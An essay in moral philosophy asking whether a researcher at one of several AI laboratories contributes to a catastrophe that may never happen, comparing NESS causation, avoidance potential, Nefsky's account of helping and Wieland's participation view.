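# Contributing to a risk of catastrophe and contributing to the catastrophe itself

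## What a contributor contributes to when the harm may never come

People often do harm together that none of them could do alone. Herders who each graze a few cattle too many can strip a common pasture, and millions of drivers help to warm the climate, though one herder or driver more or less may change nothing. Moral philosophers and legal theorists have several accounts of how a person can contribute to such a harm, that is, be part of what causes it, without affecting whether it happens. Most of these accounts concern harms that occur. It is less clear what each person contributes to when people together create a danger that may pass without hurting anyone.

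Suppose three laboratories are building the same technology, which could kill a great many people if it went wrong. A researcher at one of them knows this. If she resigned, her laboratory would hire someone just as good. If her laboratory closed, the other two would carry on and the danger would be as great as before. No catastrophe has happened, and perhaps none ever will. Is she contributing to anything she could be blamed for, and if so, to what?

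The case is simplified, but some people in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry describe their own position in similar terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both were "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Others said that the companies were too intent on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose ideas underlie today's systems, said in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). At a conference in 2025, he guessed that things might have been delayed by a week or two without him, and said he therefore did not feel that guilty (TMTPost, *Hinton Tells Me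 That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He also pointed out that a large number of people had developed AI together (TMTPost, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*). That point does not help him in the way the short delay does, because each person who helps build something is still one of its builders.

### Why "it would have happened anyway" seems to excuse

The excuse rests on the plausible idea that if things will go the same for everyone whether or not I act, then my acting seems pointless, at least as a way of helping them. Nefsky (2023) describes the worry this way in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, although she thinks it can be answered. By this reasoning, the researcher's resignation seems pointless because she would give up her job without making anyone safer.

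A legal test seems to support her. Anglo-American courts usually decide whether a defendant in fact caused a harm by asking whether the victim would have suffered it but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* traces the appeal of this "but-for" test to our habit of blaming people more when they bring about bad results than when they merely try to. If results matter that much, it seems we should care whether the result would have happened anyway.

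Accepting the excuse makes another common judgement harder to explain, as Barry and Øverland show with a story in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into a lake. The water rises over a small island and drowns Robinson, who lives there. Fifty loads or fewer would have been enough, so Tom and each of the others can say that Robinson would have died without their contribution. A sceptic may accept that none of them did wrong. But suppose somebody could have saved Robinson by harming the shovellers. Most of us would think it acceptable to impose much more harm on them than on an innocent bystander, and the sceptic has to explain why, if they had no duty to refrain. Barry and Øverland don't think this refutes the sceptic, who can reply that we condemn Tom because people in his position can rarely be certain that their act will change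 nothing, and that the intuition persists even when the story says he is certain.

### How a person can be a cause without making a difference

Sufficient-set accounts of causation reject the but-for test as the test of who contributed to an outcome. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use the best known of these accounts, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. On this test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually hold and together guarantee the outcome, and the set would not guarantee the outcome without it. The condition must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the outcome.

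In their example, three people, A, B and C, are walking in the woods when they find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Any two of them could lift it, but all three do. On the but-for test, none of them caused the rescue, since the other two would have managed. But A and B together are enough to lift the trunk, and B could not lift it alone, so A is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same reasoning applies to B, and to C when paired with either of the others. All three therefore helped to cause the rescue, which is surely the intuitive answer.

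If the three laboratories had caused a catastrophe that any two of them would have been enough to cause, the same reasoning would make each laboratory a cause of it. The researcher's other excuse, that someone would have replaced her, also fails. No replacement did the work, so only her work is among the conditions that actually held. If her laboratory's part in the catastrophe needed that work, she is one of the causes.

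A person who causes a harm is not necessarily to blame for it. Braham and van Hees also require that the person chose autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, by which they mean an opportunity to avoid being a cause of the harm. Suppose two snipers fire at the same victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death. For Braham and van Hees, that is enough to hold him responsible, even though the victim would have died anyway.

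They limit this account to responsibility for what has actually happened, because nothing counts as a NESS cause of a catastrophe until a set of conditions sufficient for the catastrophe obtains, and if there is no catastrophe, there was no such set. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) has since used a version of the test to look ahead, applying it to plans involving several agents. It does so because simpler tests, such as whether one agent could have prevented the outcome while the others acted as they did, can fail when the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more contributors than it needs. But there too the agent is responsible for an outcome that occurs in the plan, whereas the researcher can at present point only to a risk.

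### Risk, pure risk and imposing a risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word. In ordinary speech, a risk may be an unwanted event that might happen, or the cause of one. The word can also mean the probability of the event, while the standard technical sense in many disciplines is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Probability alone is the most useful sense for the laboratories because it separates how likely a catastrophe is from how bad it would be. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* likewise treats a risk of harm as a positive probability of a harmful event.

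A pure risk is a risk of harm that never leads to that harm. Stefánsson's example is a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress, and she lives out her life without learning of the condition. He and some others also require that the person not know about the risk, so that fear does not count among its effects. The broader definition, without this requirement, suits the laboratories better because many people know about them and worry.

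To impose a risk is to expose other people to it by one's conduct, typically without their consent. The definition of risking a harm can decide the argument in advance. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defines it as increasing the possibility that the harm will come about, and notes that this requires a baseline for measuring the increase. If the baseline is what would have happened without the researcher, she increases nothing and so, by definition, risks nothing. The encyclopedia's entry on risk suggests a looser approach that leaves her case open, because a moral assessment of risk-taking would consider, among other things, who contributes causally to the risk and with what intentions.

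The kind of probability also matters. Stefánsson sets out the two standard readings. A subjective probability is somebody's degree of belief, usually that of a person with the evidence we would expect a reasonable person to have. An objective probability does not depend on what anyone believes, and writers on the ethics of risk mostly treat it as a frequency: a one-in-ten risk of a heart attack means that a tenth of relevantly similar people have one. A walker who cannot tell a grass snake from a viper may reasonably think there is some probability that a grass snake will poison her, but the objective probability is zero because grass snakes have no poison.

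Nobody has a record of relevantly similar laboratories, with and without catastrophes, from which to calculate how often catastrophes occur. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That figure is a probability based on Hubinger's own evidence. The objective chance may be higher or lower, or no objective chance may exist.

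The probability of disaster on the available evidence and the actual danger can also change independently, so a person can contribute to one without contributing to the other. A tester who finds a flaw in the technology and publishes it raises the probability of disaster on everyone's evidence, although she has not added any danger. An engineer who introduces a flaw that nobody notices adds danger without raising that probability.

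### Four relations between an act and a harm

With these terms in hand, we can separate four things that "contributing to a catastrophe" might mean.

| Relation | Everyday example | Must the harm occur? | Must the act change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being part of what causes the harm | Three neighbours empty oil into a pond that two cans would have poisoned, and the fish die. | Yes | No |
| Running a chance of being part of what causes the harm | A guest takes cake that is sure to run out before the last child is served, and hers may be one of the slices that used it up. | No | No |
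| Being part of what makes the harm probable | Three tenants pile boxes on a fire escape that two piles would have blocked, and there is never a fire. | No | No |
| Making the harm more probable than it would otherwise have been | A man drives home drunk along a quiet road and arrives safely. | No | Yes, the probability |

Barry and Øverland base their own answer to the sceptic on the chance of being part of what causes the harm. In their view Tom's reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome is and on how likely he is to end up in the set of conditions that actually brings it about. If forty loads flood the island and fifty-one people shovel, that likelihood is forty in fifty-one. It falls as more people join in, and so does the weight of his reason. (Nefsky asks instead whether, when the agent acts, the outcome might still fail to occur for want of enough such acts, a condition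 that Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, restates in detail.)

Barry and Øverland distinguish this chance from a chance of making a difference. Suppose one load is enough to drown Robinson and fifty-one people shovel. Tom then has a one-in-fifty-one chance of being the person who kills him. If Tom instead pointed a revolver with fifty-one chambers and one bullet at Robinson and pulled the trigger, his chance of killing him would be the same. But only the revolver gives Tom a chance of killing someone who would otherwise have lived, and Barry and Øverland think this makes it considerably worse. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) questions whether membership of the set carries much moral weight, on the grounds that belonging to a group that causes harm is not the same as causing harm, at least if causing harm means that the harm would not otherwise have happened.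 Defenders of the NESS test would reject that condition, and therefore the objection, which shows how much depends on the choice of test.

Robinson's death is certain in these stories, and the only uncertainty is who caused it. The researcher faces a further uncertainty, since the catastrophe may never happen. If it doesn't, she ran a chance of being part of the cause of a catastrophe but was not part of the cause of one. The tenants' boxes, by contrast, are already blocking the fire escape. Each tenant is therefore already part of what would make a death probable in a fire, whether or not a fire ever happens, and we can find out now who put the boxes there.

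A tenant may not have raised the probability of harm. Two piles were enough to block the stairs, so given the other two, the third left everyone in exactly as much danger as before. Some formal work on responsibility counts only increases in probability. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) considers the NESS test but adopts the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's assumption that the causal connection relevant to responsibility is an increase in the objective chance of the outcome. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) starts from the agent's own beliefs and compares how likely the outcome was under each of two actions. If she thinks she can have no effect, we can "hardly blame" her. A researcher who is sure that the other laboratories will go on regardless would score zero on either measure. So would the tenant with the third pile, provided that he knew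 about the other two.

An act can also cause a harm while lowering its probability. A doctor gives a patient a drug that makes death much less likely, but the patient dies of a rare reaction to it. The death would not have happened without the drug. Courts do not hold people liable in such cases, usually because, according to the encyclopedia's survey of causation in the law, they find that the defendant did not cause the harm. A philosopher who separates causing a harm from raising its probability would say that the doctor caused the death but is not to blame for it.

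### What divides the positions

People disagree about whether a risk can be an outcome that has contributors. Tenants can certainly contribute to blocking a fire escape, but somebody might deny that the risk is a further thing they contributed to. On that view, the NESS test cannot be applied until a person is hurt. If a level of risk can itself be an outcome, the researcher could be a cause of the danger by the same reasoning that made each walker a cause of the rescue, even though the other laboratories would have kept the danger just as high.

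Philosophers also disagree about whether being put at risk is a harm. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that it is not, because a risk by itself cannot interfere with anyone's interests, though he allows that imposing one may be wrong. Stefánsson and Placani each argue that some risks are harms. If that is true of the kind of risk the laboratories create, the researcher may be contributing to a harm that has already occurred, and the accounts designed for such harms might apply to her with little change. If Rowe is right, anyone who wants to criticise her needs a reason other than that the risk is itself a harm.

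If blame depends on the result, nobody can say how much the researcher is to blame until the technology has either caused a catastrophe or proved safe, which may not happen in her lifetime. If blame does not depend on the result, we still have to decide what in her conduct to blame her for, and different answers lead to different verdicts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) compares three measures of an individual's contribution: how far the act increased the guaranteed likelihood of a bad outcome, whether the agent failed to avoid a possible bad outcome, and how much more risk the agent took than her least risky option carried. If the danger is the same whatever the researcher does, she took no extra risk and is not responsible under the third measure, but she is responsible under the second because she did not avoid a possible bad outcome.

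## The view that only a harm that happens can be contributed to

A man who gives money towards a hospital that nobody builds may be generous, but he has not contributed to a hospital, because there isn't one. The researcher's position looks similar. She has contributed to her laboratory's software and to its success, since both exist, but not to a catastrophe, since none has happened.

We treat credit this way. Nobody would thank the researcher today for lives the technology might one day save by curing diseases. If she cannot yet take credit for those cures, it is hard to see why she should already bear a share of the blame for deaths that have not happened. The people who built nuclear missiles in the 1960s contributed to an arms race, and perhaps to a danger, but not to a nuclear war between the superpowers, because no such war occurred.

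Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, uses a definition on which nothing causes an outcome unless the outcome actually happens, and he calls causality "purely retrospective". Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, rejects that definition but keeps the requirement that the outcome happen. So the researcher's critic cannot avoid this requirement just by replacing the NESS test with one of these rival definitions.

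Someone who holds this view can still call the researcher reckless, or want the law to stop her, while denying that she has contributed to a catastrophe. Beckers describes a similar case in which two assassins fire at the same victim, one slightly faster than the other. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. The slower assassin did not cause the death, but Beckers thinks his act is obviously still blameworthy.

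### Three conditions for responsibility

Braham and van Hees offer the most developed theory of this kind. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if and only if he was a cause of it, chose autonomously, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their standard for autonomy is very low. A driver who gives up his car to an armed carjacker, knowing that the man will use it in a bank robbery, still chooses autonomously in their sense. If people are hurt in the robbery, the driver is not responsible, because he had no reasonable alternative.

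For the causal condition, they apply the NESS test to a game in which each person chooses one of several actions and the combination of choices determines the outcome. A group's choices are sufficient for an outcome if that outcome will follow no matter what everyone else does.

If the outcome never occurs, no group made choices sufficient for it, so nobody is responsible for it, however dangerously they all behaved. Braham and van Hees accept this because they hold that "responsibility implies causation" and deal only with retrospective responsibility, not with what people owe to the future. Their measure of how much each person contributed, in *Degrees of Causation* (2009), also applies only to actual events. The researcher may well meet the other two conditions already, since she chose her work freely and could probably find another job, but she fails the causal condition because there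 has been no catastrophe.

### What we can say before the catastrophe

One reply is to wait and see. Braham and van Hees give an example, for another purpose, that illustrates why. An assassin gives his victim a poison in the morning that would kill him in the late afternoon. If by noon nothing can save the victim, the assassin has already done everything that will make him a cause of the death. If a doctor might still arrive with an antidote, it remains open whether the assassin will have caused a death. The researcher could be in either position, because the laboratories may already have made a catastrophe inevitable, or it may depend on what people do next year. Since nobody can tell which, a cautious judge withholds judgment for now.

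A defender of the view can also say something conditional: if the catastrophe came, the researcher would be one of its causes. This may be true already, and it would be useful to know who would have to answer for a disaster. But it takes no account of how likely the disaster is. A sober driver and a drunk one would each be a cause of a death if they ran somebody over, and that gives us no reason to criticise the sober driver. The conditional may also be false for some catastrophes. If another laboratory's system caused the disaster before the researcher's own laboratory had finished building anything, she would be like the slower assassin. (The original theory has trouble with that assassin. Beckers, in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (2019), points out that he would count as a cause on it, because the game contains only the two men's choices and not whose bullet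 arrived first.)

Or the defender might hold her responsible for something else that has already happened. McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, imagines a company whose new policies need a yes from both the Chair and the chief executive. Both vote no. The secretary opens the chief executive's envelope and declares the motion lost without looking at the Chair's vote, and the company goes bankrupt as a result. The Chair seems as responsible as the chief executive, although a vote that nobody read can hardly have caused anything. One solution McHugh considers is to hold the Chair responsible for attempting to cause the result, much as the law treats attempted murder as a crime in itself. An attempt happens whether or not it succeeds, so this solution fits the view well. But it doesn't cover the researcher, who is not trying to cause a catastrophe.

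Her conduct seems wrong because there is some chance that a catastrophe will happen and she will be among its causes. The remaining reply is to judge her by that chance.

### Avoidance potential

Braham and van Hees already have a measure for comparing such chances, which they need for their condition about reasonable opportunity. They call it "avoidance potential". To find an option's avoidance potential, we list the combinations of choices that the other people might feasibly make. In the 2009 draft of the theory, a combination is feasible if it belongs to some equilibrium, which is roughly a way rational people might play the game given what they want. We then count the combinations in which the person who takes the option would not be a cause of the harm. A higher count makes the option a better way to avoid being a cause. Someone who helped cause the harm is responsible for it if she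 had another option with a higher count and we could reasonably have demanded that she take it.

In Two Snipers, their case of two men who fire at the same moment, Sniper 2 will shoot whatever happens, so Sniper 1 has only one feasible combination to consider. If Sniper 1 fires, his bullet is enough to kill, so he is a cause of the death and the count for firing is zero. If he holds his fire, the other bullet kills the victim and Sniper 1 is not a cause, so the count for holding fire is one. Because holding fire has the higher count and it was reasonable to demand it of him, he is responsible for the death. His own determination to kill does not excuse him, because only other people's choices limit what is feasible. They remark that a theory that excused him for that reason would be strange.

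They reach the same result for herders on a common pasture. Each herder does best by grazing as many cattle as he can, whatever the others do, so each can expect the others not to hold back. A herder who cut his herd would not save the pasture, but he would not be among the causes of its ruin. If each herder's unrestricted grazing belongs to some group of herders' grazing that was just enough to ruin the pasture, all of them are responsible. Laboratories that race because their rivals are racing would have no better excuse than the herders, at least if their race ended in disaster.

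Another of Braham and van Hees's examples fits their definition less well. Joan would like to attend a wedding with two friends. One friend is going to a concert whatever happens, and the other will come to the wedding only if all three go. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend instead. Braham and van Hees think it would be counterintuitive to hold her responsible for the fact that the three were not at the wedding together, since that was never feasible. Yet if she had gone to the wedding alone, her friends' absence would have been enough to prevent the three from being there together, and she would not have been a cause of that outcome. Her position has the same structure as Sniper 1's, so she seems to be responsible by their definition. Anyone who thinks Joan is not responsible because her friends had already made the outcome unavoidable will also find the researcher's excuse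 somewhat persuasive. The seriousness of a killing may explain why we find that kind of excuse less persuasive in Two Snipers, but the definition of avoidance potential does not take seriousness into account.

### From a count to a probability

In the version of the theory that Braham and van Hees published in *Mind* in 2012, avoidance potential was still central, but they now understood it as a probability. Beckers summarises the published condition as the person's belief that some reasonable alternative was less likely to be a NESS cause of the outcome. Halpern adds that the probabilities of other people's choices need not come from any equilibrium. So Sniper 1 can use his own estimate of whether the other man will fire, and no longer has to work out how rational snipers would behave.

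Halpern describes avoidance potential, "roughly speaking", as the probability that an act does not result in the outcome. This reading would change the verdict in Two Snipers, where the victim is equally certain to die whatever Sniper 1 does. McHugh quotes a passage from the 2012 article that rules it out. An assassin who did not shoot would not have prevented the death, but he "would have ensured that he would not be causally effective for it". Braham and van Hees later wrote in *Voids or Fragmentation*, again, that the condition concerns lowering the probability that one's own act is a NESS condition for the outcome, and denied that it requires control over the outcome.

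*Voids or Fragmentation* also contains a case in which nobody could have lowered that probability. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. They guess differently between two equally likely places and miss each other. Neither is responsible for this, because each had the same chance of causing it wherever he went. A researcher whose only alternative was a similar job at one of the other two laboratories might be able to make the same argument.

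The causal condition did not change between 2009 and 2012. Beckers's summary of the published theory begins "Given that the outcome O occurred" and then covers what the person believed about her alternatives.

### The researcher's chance of being a cause

To apply avoidance potential to the researcher, we need to add a source of uncertainty. In the original games, the outcome is certain once everybody has chosen, but the researcher could know what all three laboratories were going to do and still not know whether the technology would kill anyone. Beckers restates the theory so that a person's probabilities can also cover how the world works, so we can treat the danger of the technology as one more thing she is unsure about.

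Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, any two of the three laboratories would be enough to cause a catastrophe. All three will certainly carry on, and hers will hire a replacement if she leaves. Her laboratory's part in any catastrophe would depend on the work that she or the replacement does from now on. The percentages are only for illustration.

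| What she does | Probability of a catastrophe | Probability that she is one of its causes | Avoidance potential as a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Resigns, and a replacement does the work | 10% | 0% | 2 |

The last column uses the method of the 2009 draft, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the two cases. She avoids being a cause in both cases if she resigns, but only in the safe case if she stays. The count would be the same even if the probability of danger were one in a million, which is a good reason to prefer the later version. On either version she could do better by resigning, although that would not make anyone safer.

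These figures leave out the work she has already done. If her laboratory keeps using her old code, she may be a cause of a catastrophe long after she has left. Changing jobs could have done little to lower Hinton's chance of being a cause, because all the developers build on his ideas.

If another option would have given her a lower chance of being a cause, that counts against her only if we could reasonably have demanded that she take it. Braham and van Hees call such options "eligible", and they deliberately leave it to another moral theory to say which options qualify. They don't think a herder has to keep all his cattle at home if his family would starve, though he may have to keep some there. A well-paid researcher with other offers could hardly claim the same excuse. The condition matters a great deal because almost anyone who supplies the laboratories, down to the electrician, might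 have a tiny chance of being part of the cause of a catastrophe and could bring it to zero by working elsewhere. If they are not all responsible after a disaster, it must be because we could not reasonably have demanded that they all leave.

Even so, a high chance of being a cause does not make anyone responsible on Braham and van Hees's theory. If the technology proves safe, the researcher will have run an avoidable 10 per cent chance of being a cause, but she will not be responsible for anything, because she never met the causal condition. To criticise her for the chance itself, we would have to use the theory's comparison of options on its own. Barry and Øverland do something close to this when they weigh Tom's reason not to shovel by how likely he is to be among the causes of Robinson's death.

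### Guidance before the event

A theory that assigns responsibility only after a catastrophe can still guide a researcher who has to decide now whether to resign. Drivers take care because they can foresee that others would hold them responsible if they killed someone. The researcher can likewise foresee that she would be responsible for a catastrophe if she had stayed when she could reasonably have left. This answers the objection that the theory is useless to her, if that objection assumes that people cannot act on a verdict before anyone gives it.

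Braham and van Hees intend their theory to have this practical side. At the end of the draft they write that a person who is responsible for a bad outcome could and should have chosen an eligible act with a higher avoidance potential. They compare this with Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. They say their own view of our duties is stronger, because a person can breach the duty even when she could not have prevented the harm. The researcher can therefore rank her options today without knowing whether a catastrophe will come. The complaint that she has no guidance thus largely fails against the chance-of-being-a-cause version.

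Following this guidance can make the outcome worse. McHugh discusses a common reply to people who say that someone else will do it if they don't, which is that they should let someone else do it and be responsible. But the other person may do more harm. In McHugh's simplified model of the oil trade, each of the two countries suffers a harm of 2 if Norway sells the oil and 4 if its competitor does, while the seller earns 7 either way. If Norway withdraws, the competitor steps in and the two countries together lose 1 instead of gaining 3, though Norway has avoided being a cause of the damage. A careful researcher whose replacement would be careless faces the same choice. Beckers also objects that a person can lower her chance of being a cause while making the harm itself more likely.

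Braham and van Hees could answer that an option is not eligible if taking it would make things much worse. They already allow that whether an option is eligible depends on what other people are doing, so a lie may become eligible if it would prevent a serious wrong. But then the researcher would have to compare the likely consequences and settle what she may reasonably do before avoidance potential could help her choose.

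### When nobody is left to judge

The objection about extinction concerns the purpose of holding people responsible. Braham and van Hees describe responsibility as a "weak" incentive device: approval and disapproval, even if only from a person's own conscience, change how she behaves later. In *Voids or Fragmentation* they write that holding someone responsible signals that she should change or maintain her conduct. Suppose the catastrophe kills everyone. On this view, nobody has contributed to it until it happens. Once it has happened, the researcher and many others have contributed, but nobody is left to disapprove of them and they have no later conduct to change. If there were survivors, they could work out who had contributed and treat them accordingly, and others could learn from it.

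This does not show that the theory is false. If the researcher's work helped to kill everyone, it would be true that she had helped to kill everyone, even if nobody were left to say so. Nor would extinction be what Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void, an outcome for which nobody is responsible, because many people might be responsible for it. But they want to avoid voids because a system of responsibility should help us to govern ourselves, and responsibility that begins only at extinction would help us no more than a void does.

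Fear of a future verdict is a weaker answer here than it was to the demand for guidance. A reckless driver has reason to fear the victim's family, the courts and years of remorse, but the researcher knows she will face none of these if her work contributes to an extinction. She may still care now whether she becomes one of the people who caused it, but then her own view of what she is doing motivates her, not the prospect that anyone will hold her to account.

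Judging her by her chance of being a cause answers this objection better, because living people can make that judgement while she can still respond to it. They can criticise her if she does not take a reasonable alternative that would make her less likely to be a cause. But this works only if they drop the requirement that the outcome must have occurred, and they are then criticising her for taking an avoidable chance of being a cause. Someone who believes that only actual harms have contributors can accept this criticism and still insist that she has contributed to nothing, but his account of contribution then plays no part in the only judgement of her that anyone could make in time.

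## Accounts that judge the act while the outcome is still open

Someone who signs a petition doesn't know whether it will succeed, and her reason for signing doesn't depend on its success. Several philosophers explain our reasons in collective cases in a similar way, by considering the act when the person does it, while the outcome is still open. If they are right, we don't have to wait to see whether a catastrophe comes before saying that the researcher has a reason to stop working on the technology.

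### Helping without making a difference

In a large election, one vote will almost certainly not change the result. Yet many voters think their vote makes a little progress towards electing their candidate. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that they are partly right, because an act can do something useful towards an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. But she does not think every cause of an outcome helps to bring it about, because some causes are superfluous.

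Her example is a driver who finds that somebody has already paid the parking meter until six o'clock, after which parking is free. She adds money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the cause of that, but they didn't help, because there was no chance of her getting a ticket for an unpaid meter. She might have got one for parking over the line, but coins could not have prevented that.

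Nefsky set out the exact conditions in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). As Fanciullo reports them, they apply to any type of act that could be part of what causes an outcome. Such an act could help to bring the outcome about if and only if, when the person acts:

1. the outcome may occur;
2. the outcome may fail to occur; and
3. it may fail to occur at least partly because there were not enough acts of that type.

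Nefsky's main case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand others each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. The cart will go into the desert, where each thirsty person will get an equal share of the water. One pint adds about a drop to each share, too little to feel. But while it remains open whether enough people will give, each pint could help. Nefsky compares this with a version in which Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the rest of the cart whatever people do. A donated pint would still be part of what relieves the thirst, but it could not help, because a shortage of donations could no longer leave anyone thirsty. She calls the original case open and the version with the machine closed.

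An act that could help may turn out not to have helped. If too few people give a pint and the thirst continues, nobody's pint has helped to relieve it. Each person who gave still had a reason to, because their pint could have helped.

### What the conditions require of a catastrophe

We can restate the conditions for a bad outcome by replacing the relief of thirst with a catastrophe and pouring water with work on the technology. The researcher's work could help bring about a catastrophe if the catastrophe might happen, might not happen, and might fail to happen at least partly because too few people did such work. We can say that she did help bring it about only if it happens. But the conditions can all be met even if it never does, and in that case she will still have had a reason to stop.

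The third condition is harder to meet. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of danger, all three laboratories were certain to carry on, and the only doubt was whether the technology was dangerous. A catastrophe could fail to happen because the technology was safe, but not because too few people had worked on it. As with the driver who may still get a ticket for parking over the line, the uncertainty has nothing to do with how many people contribute, so the researcher's work is superfluous on Nefsky's account.

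The third condition can hold if the laboratories might still stop, whether because enough staff leave or because two of the three companies agree to halt. The researcher may be right to think this unlikely, but her excuse works only if it is ruled out. "Somebody else would have done it" is usually a prediction about what other people will choose, and it remains unsettled while they can still choose otherwise.

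Nefsky also discusses harm that really is inevitable. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job in chemical weapons research that another candidate will take if he refuses. Many people think George has a strong moral reason to refuse. Nefsky does not deny this, but she thinks it raises the separate problem of why a person should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen anyway. She developed her account for harms that people could still prevent together, whereas Braham and van Hees's idea of avoidance potential applies directly to George, since he can avoid being a cause by turning the job down.

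### How strong the reason is

Nefsky says that the strength of a reason to help depends on how much the outcome matters and how large a causal contribution the act could make. She also thinks it plausible that the reason is strongest when the chances are about even and weakens as the outcome becomes nearly settled either way. For example, the reason to give a pint of water would be weaker if hardly anyone else is likely to give, or if a reliable rescue party is already on its way.

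One simple formula with this shape multiplies the probability that the outcome will occur by the probability that it won't. It is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly such a reason could weaken.

| Probability of catastrophe | Probability × (1 − probability) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| One in a million | about 0.000001 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

The account can give proper weight to a small chance of an enormous harm, even though the factor shrinks to almost nothing when the probability is low, provided that there is no limit on how much severity can add to the reason to hold back. Multiplying the factor by the number of deaths gives 250 for an even chance of killing a thousand people and about 8,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion. At low probabilities the result is almost the same as the probability multiplied by the number of deaths,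 which is how expected-harm reasoning would rank catastrophes. If there is a limit on what severity can add, people will have hardly any reason to avoid risking a sufficiently unlikely extinction.

The bottom row of the table is harder to accept, because it implies that a researcher contributing to an almost certain disaster has no stronger reason to stop than one whose work carries a 1 per cent risk. If the disaster is almost certain because nearly everybody is contributing, her work is also very likely to be among its causes, which seems to give her more reason to stop. Nefsky could reply that this is George's problem again. As the disaster becomes more certain, the researcher has less chance of helping to prevent it, which weakens her reason to stop, but a greater chance of being one of its causes, which strengthens it.

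The degree of openness concerns whether enough people will do the relevant acts, which is different from the probability of the catastrophe. The laboratories might be as likely to continue as to stop, while what they build is very unlikely to be dangerous. The matter would then be as open as possible, and the low probability of danger would have to weaken the reason not to contribute in some other way, perhaps by discounting the severity of the harm.

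Even where the conditions hold, the reason may be too weak to matter much. In the desert case, the outcome depends almost entirely on the donated pints. Whether three laboratories cause a catastrophe may depend far less on resignations than on laws, agreements between governments and whether engineers find ways to make the technology safe. The more these other factors matter, the less one resignation could contribute, and the less likely resignations are to prevent the disaster. The researcher's reason to resign would then rest on a small chance of making a small contribution, and her salary might outweigh it.

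A defender of Nefsky's account could say that making progress gives us a strong reason, however small the progress. But someone who relies on a tiny chance of making a difference could just as well say that any chance gives us a strong reason. Nefsky thinks such a chance can be so small that, for practical purposes, the act won't make a difference, so she can hardly ignore how small the progress is in her own account. This kind of reason applies more easily to the researcher than to a motorist, though, because a few thousand specialists share the work of building the technology, while hundreds of millions of people drive.

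It is also unclear which acts are of the same type. Giving a pint and giving a single drop are both ways of adding water, but if everybody gave a single drop, the thirst would continue. Similarly, the researcher could work less on the technology by taking Friday afternoons off, but if everyone at the laboratories did only that, the danger would hardly change. Nefsky allows that an adequate view could give people some reason to add a tiny amount, as long as it gave them a substantially stronger reason to give the full pint. Her second factor, the size of the contribution, can provide that difference in strength, but it doesn't determine how large a contribution must be to be worthwhile.

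### Groups that might have caused harm

Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, base the reason to refrain on taking part in a group. As Nefsky explains their view, a person takes part in a group that causes harm, whatever she intends, if she adds to something that causes the harm because enough others add to it too, such as the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. They claim that she has a reason to refrain even if too few others will ever join in, so that the group remains merely possible. The researcher would therefore have a reason to stop even if there were never going to be enough such work to cause a catastrophe.

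Nefsky replies that this gives people reasons they plainly don't have. If everyone in her city walked down her quiet street at the same time, people would be crushed in a stampede, but that gives her no reason to avoid walking down it on an ordinary day. She proposes counting only the groups that a person might turn out to belong to.

Wieland (2022), in *Participation and Degrees*, accepts the correction and distinguishes an actual group that causes harm, a "possibly actual" group that may become big enough to cause it, and a merely possible group that will not become big enough. His example of the last is a party during an epidemic with only a few ticketed guests, plenty of space, and no risk that the virus will spread. The guests would have caused harm if enough others had come, but this gives them no reason to stay at home.

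Whether the researcher's group is merely possible or possibly actual depends on whether we go by the facts or by the evidence. If two of the laboratories are going to close before they do any damage, her group will never be big enough, and it was merely possible all along. If we go by today's evidence, it is possibly actual. Wieland describes cases in which people lack the information to tell whether a gathering is safe, and the researcher's case is surely one of these. She then still has her reason even if no catastrophe comes. But that reason rests on the evidence that the group might cause harm, and taking part in a group that merely could have caused harm adds nothing to it.

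In Wieland's revised view, the reason also grows stronger as it becomes more certain that the group will cause harm. This matches Nefsky's account when a catastrophe is unlikely, but the two views differ when it is nearly certain. Nefsky thinks Wieland's view is wrong about harms people could still prevent, because people should have more reason to act when something depends on what they do. For someone in George's position, Wieland's ranking seems more natural.

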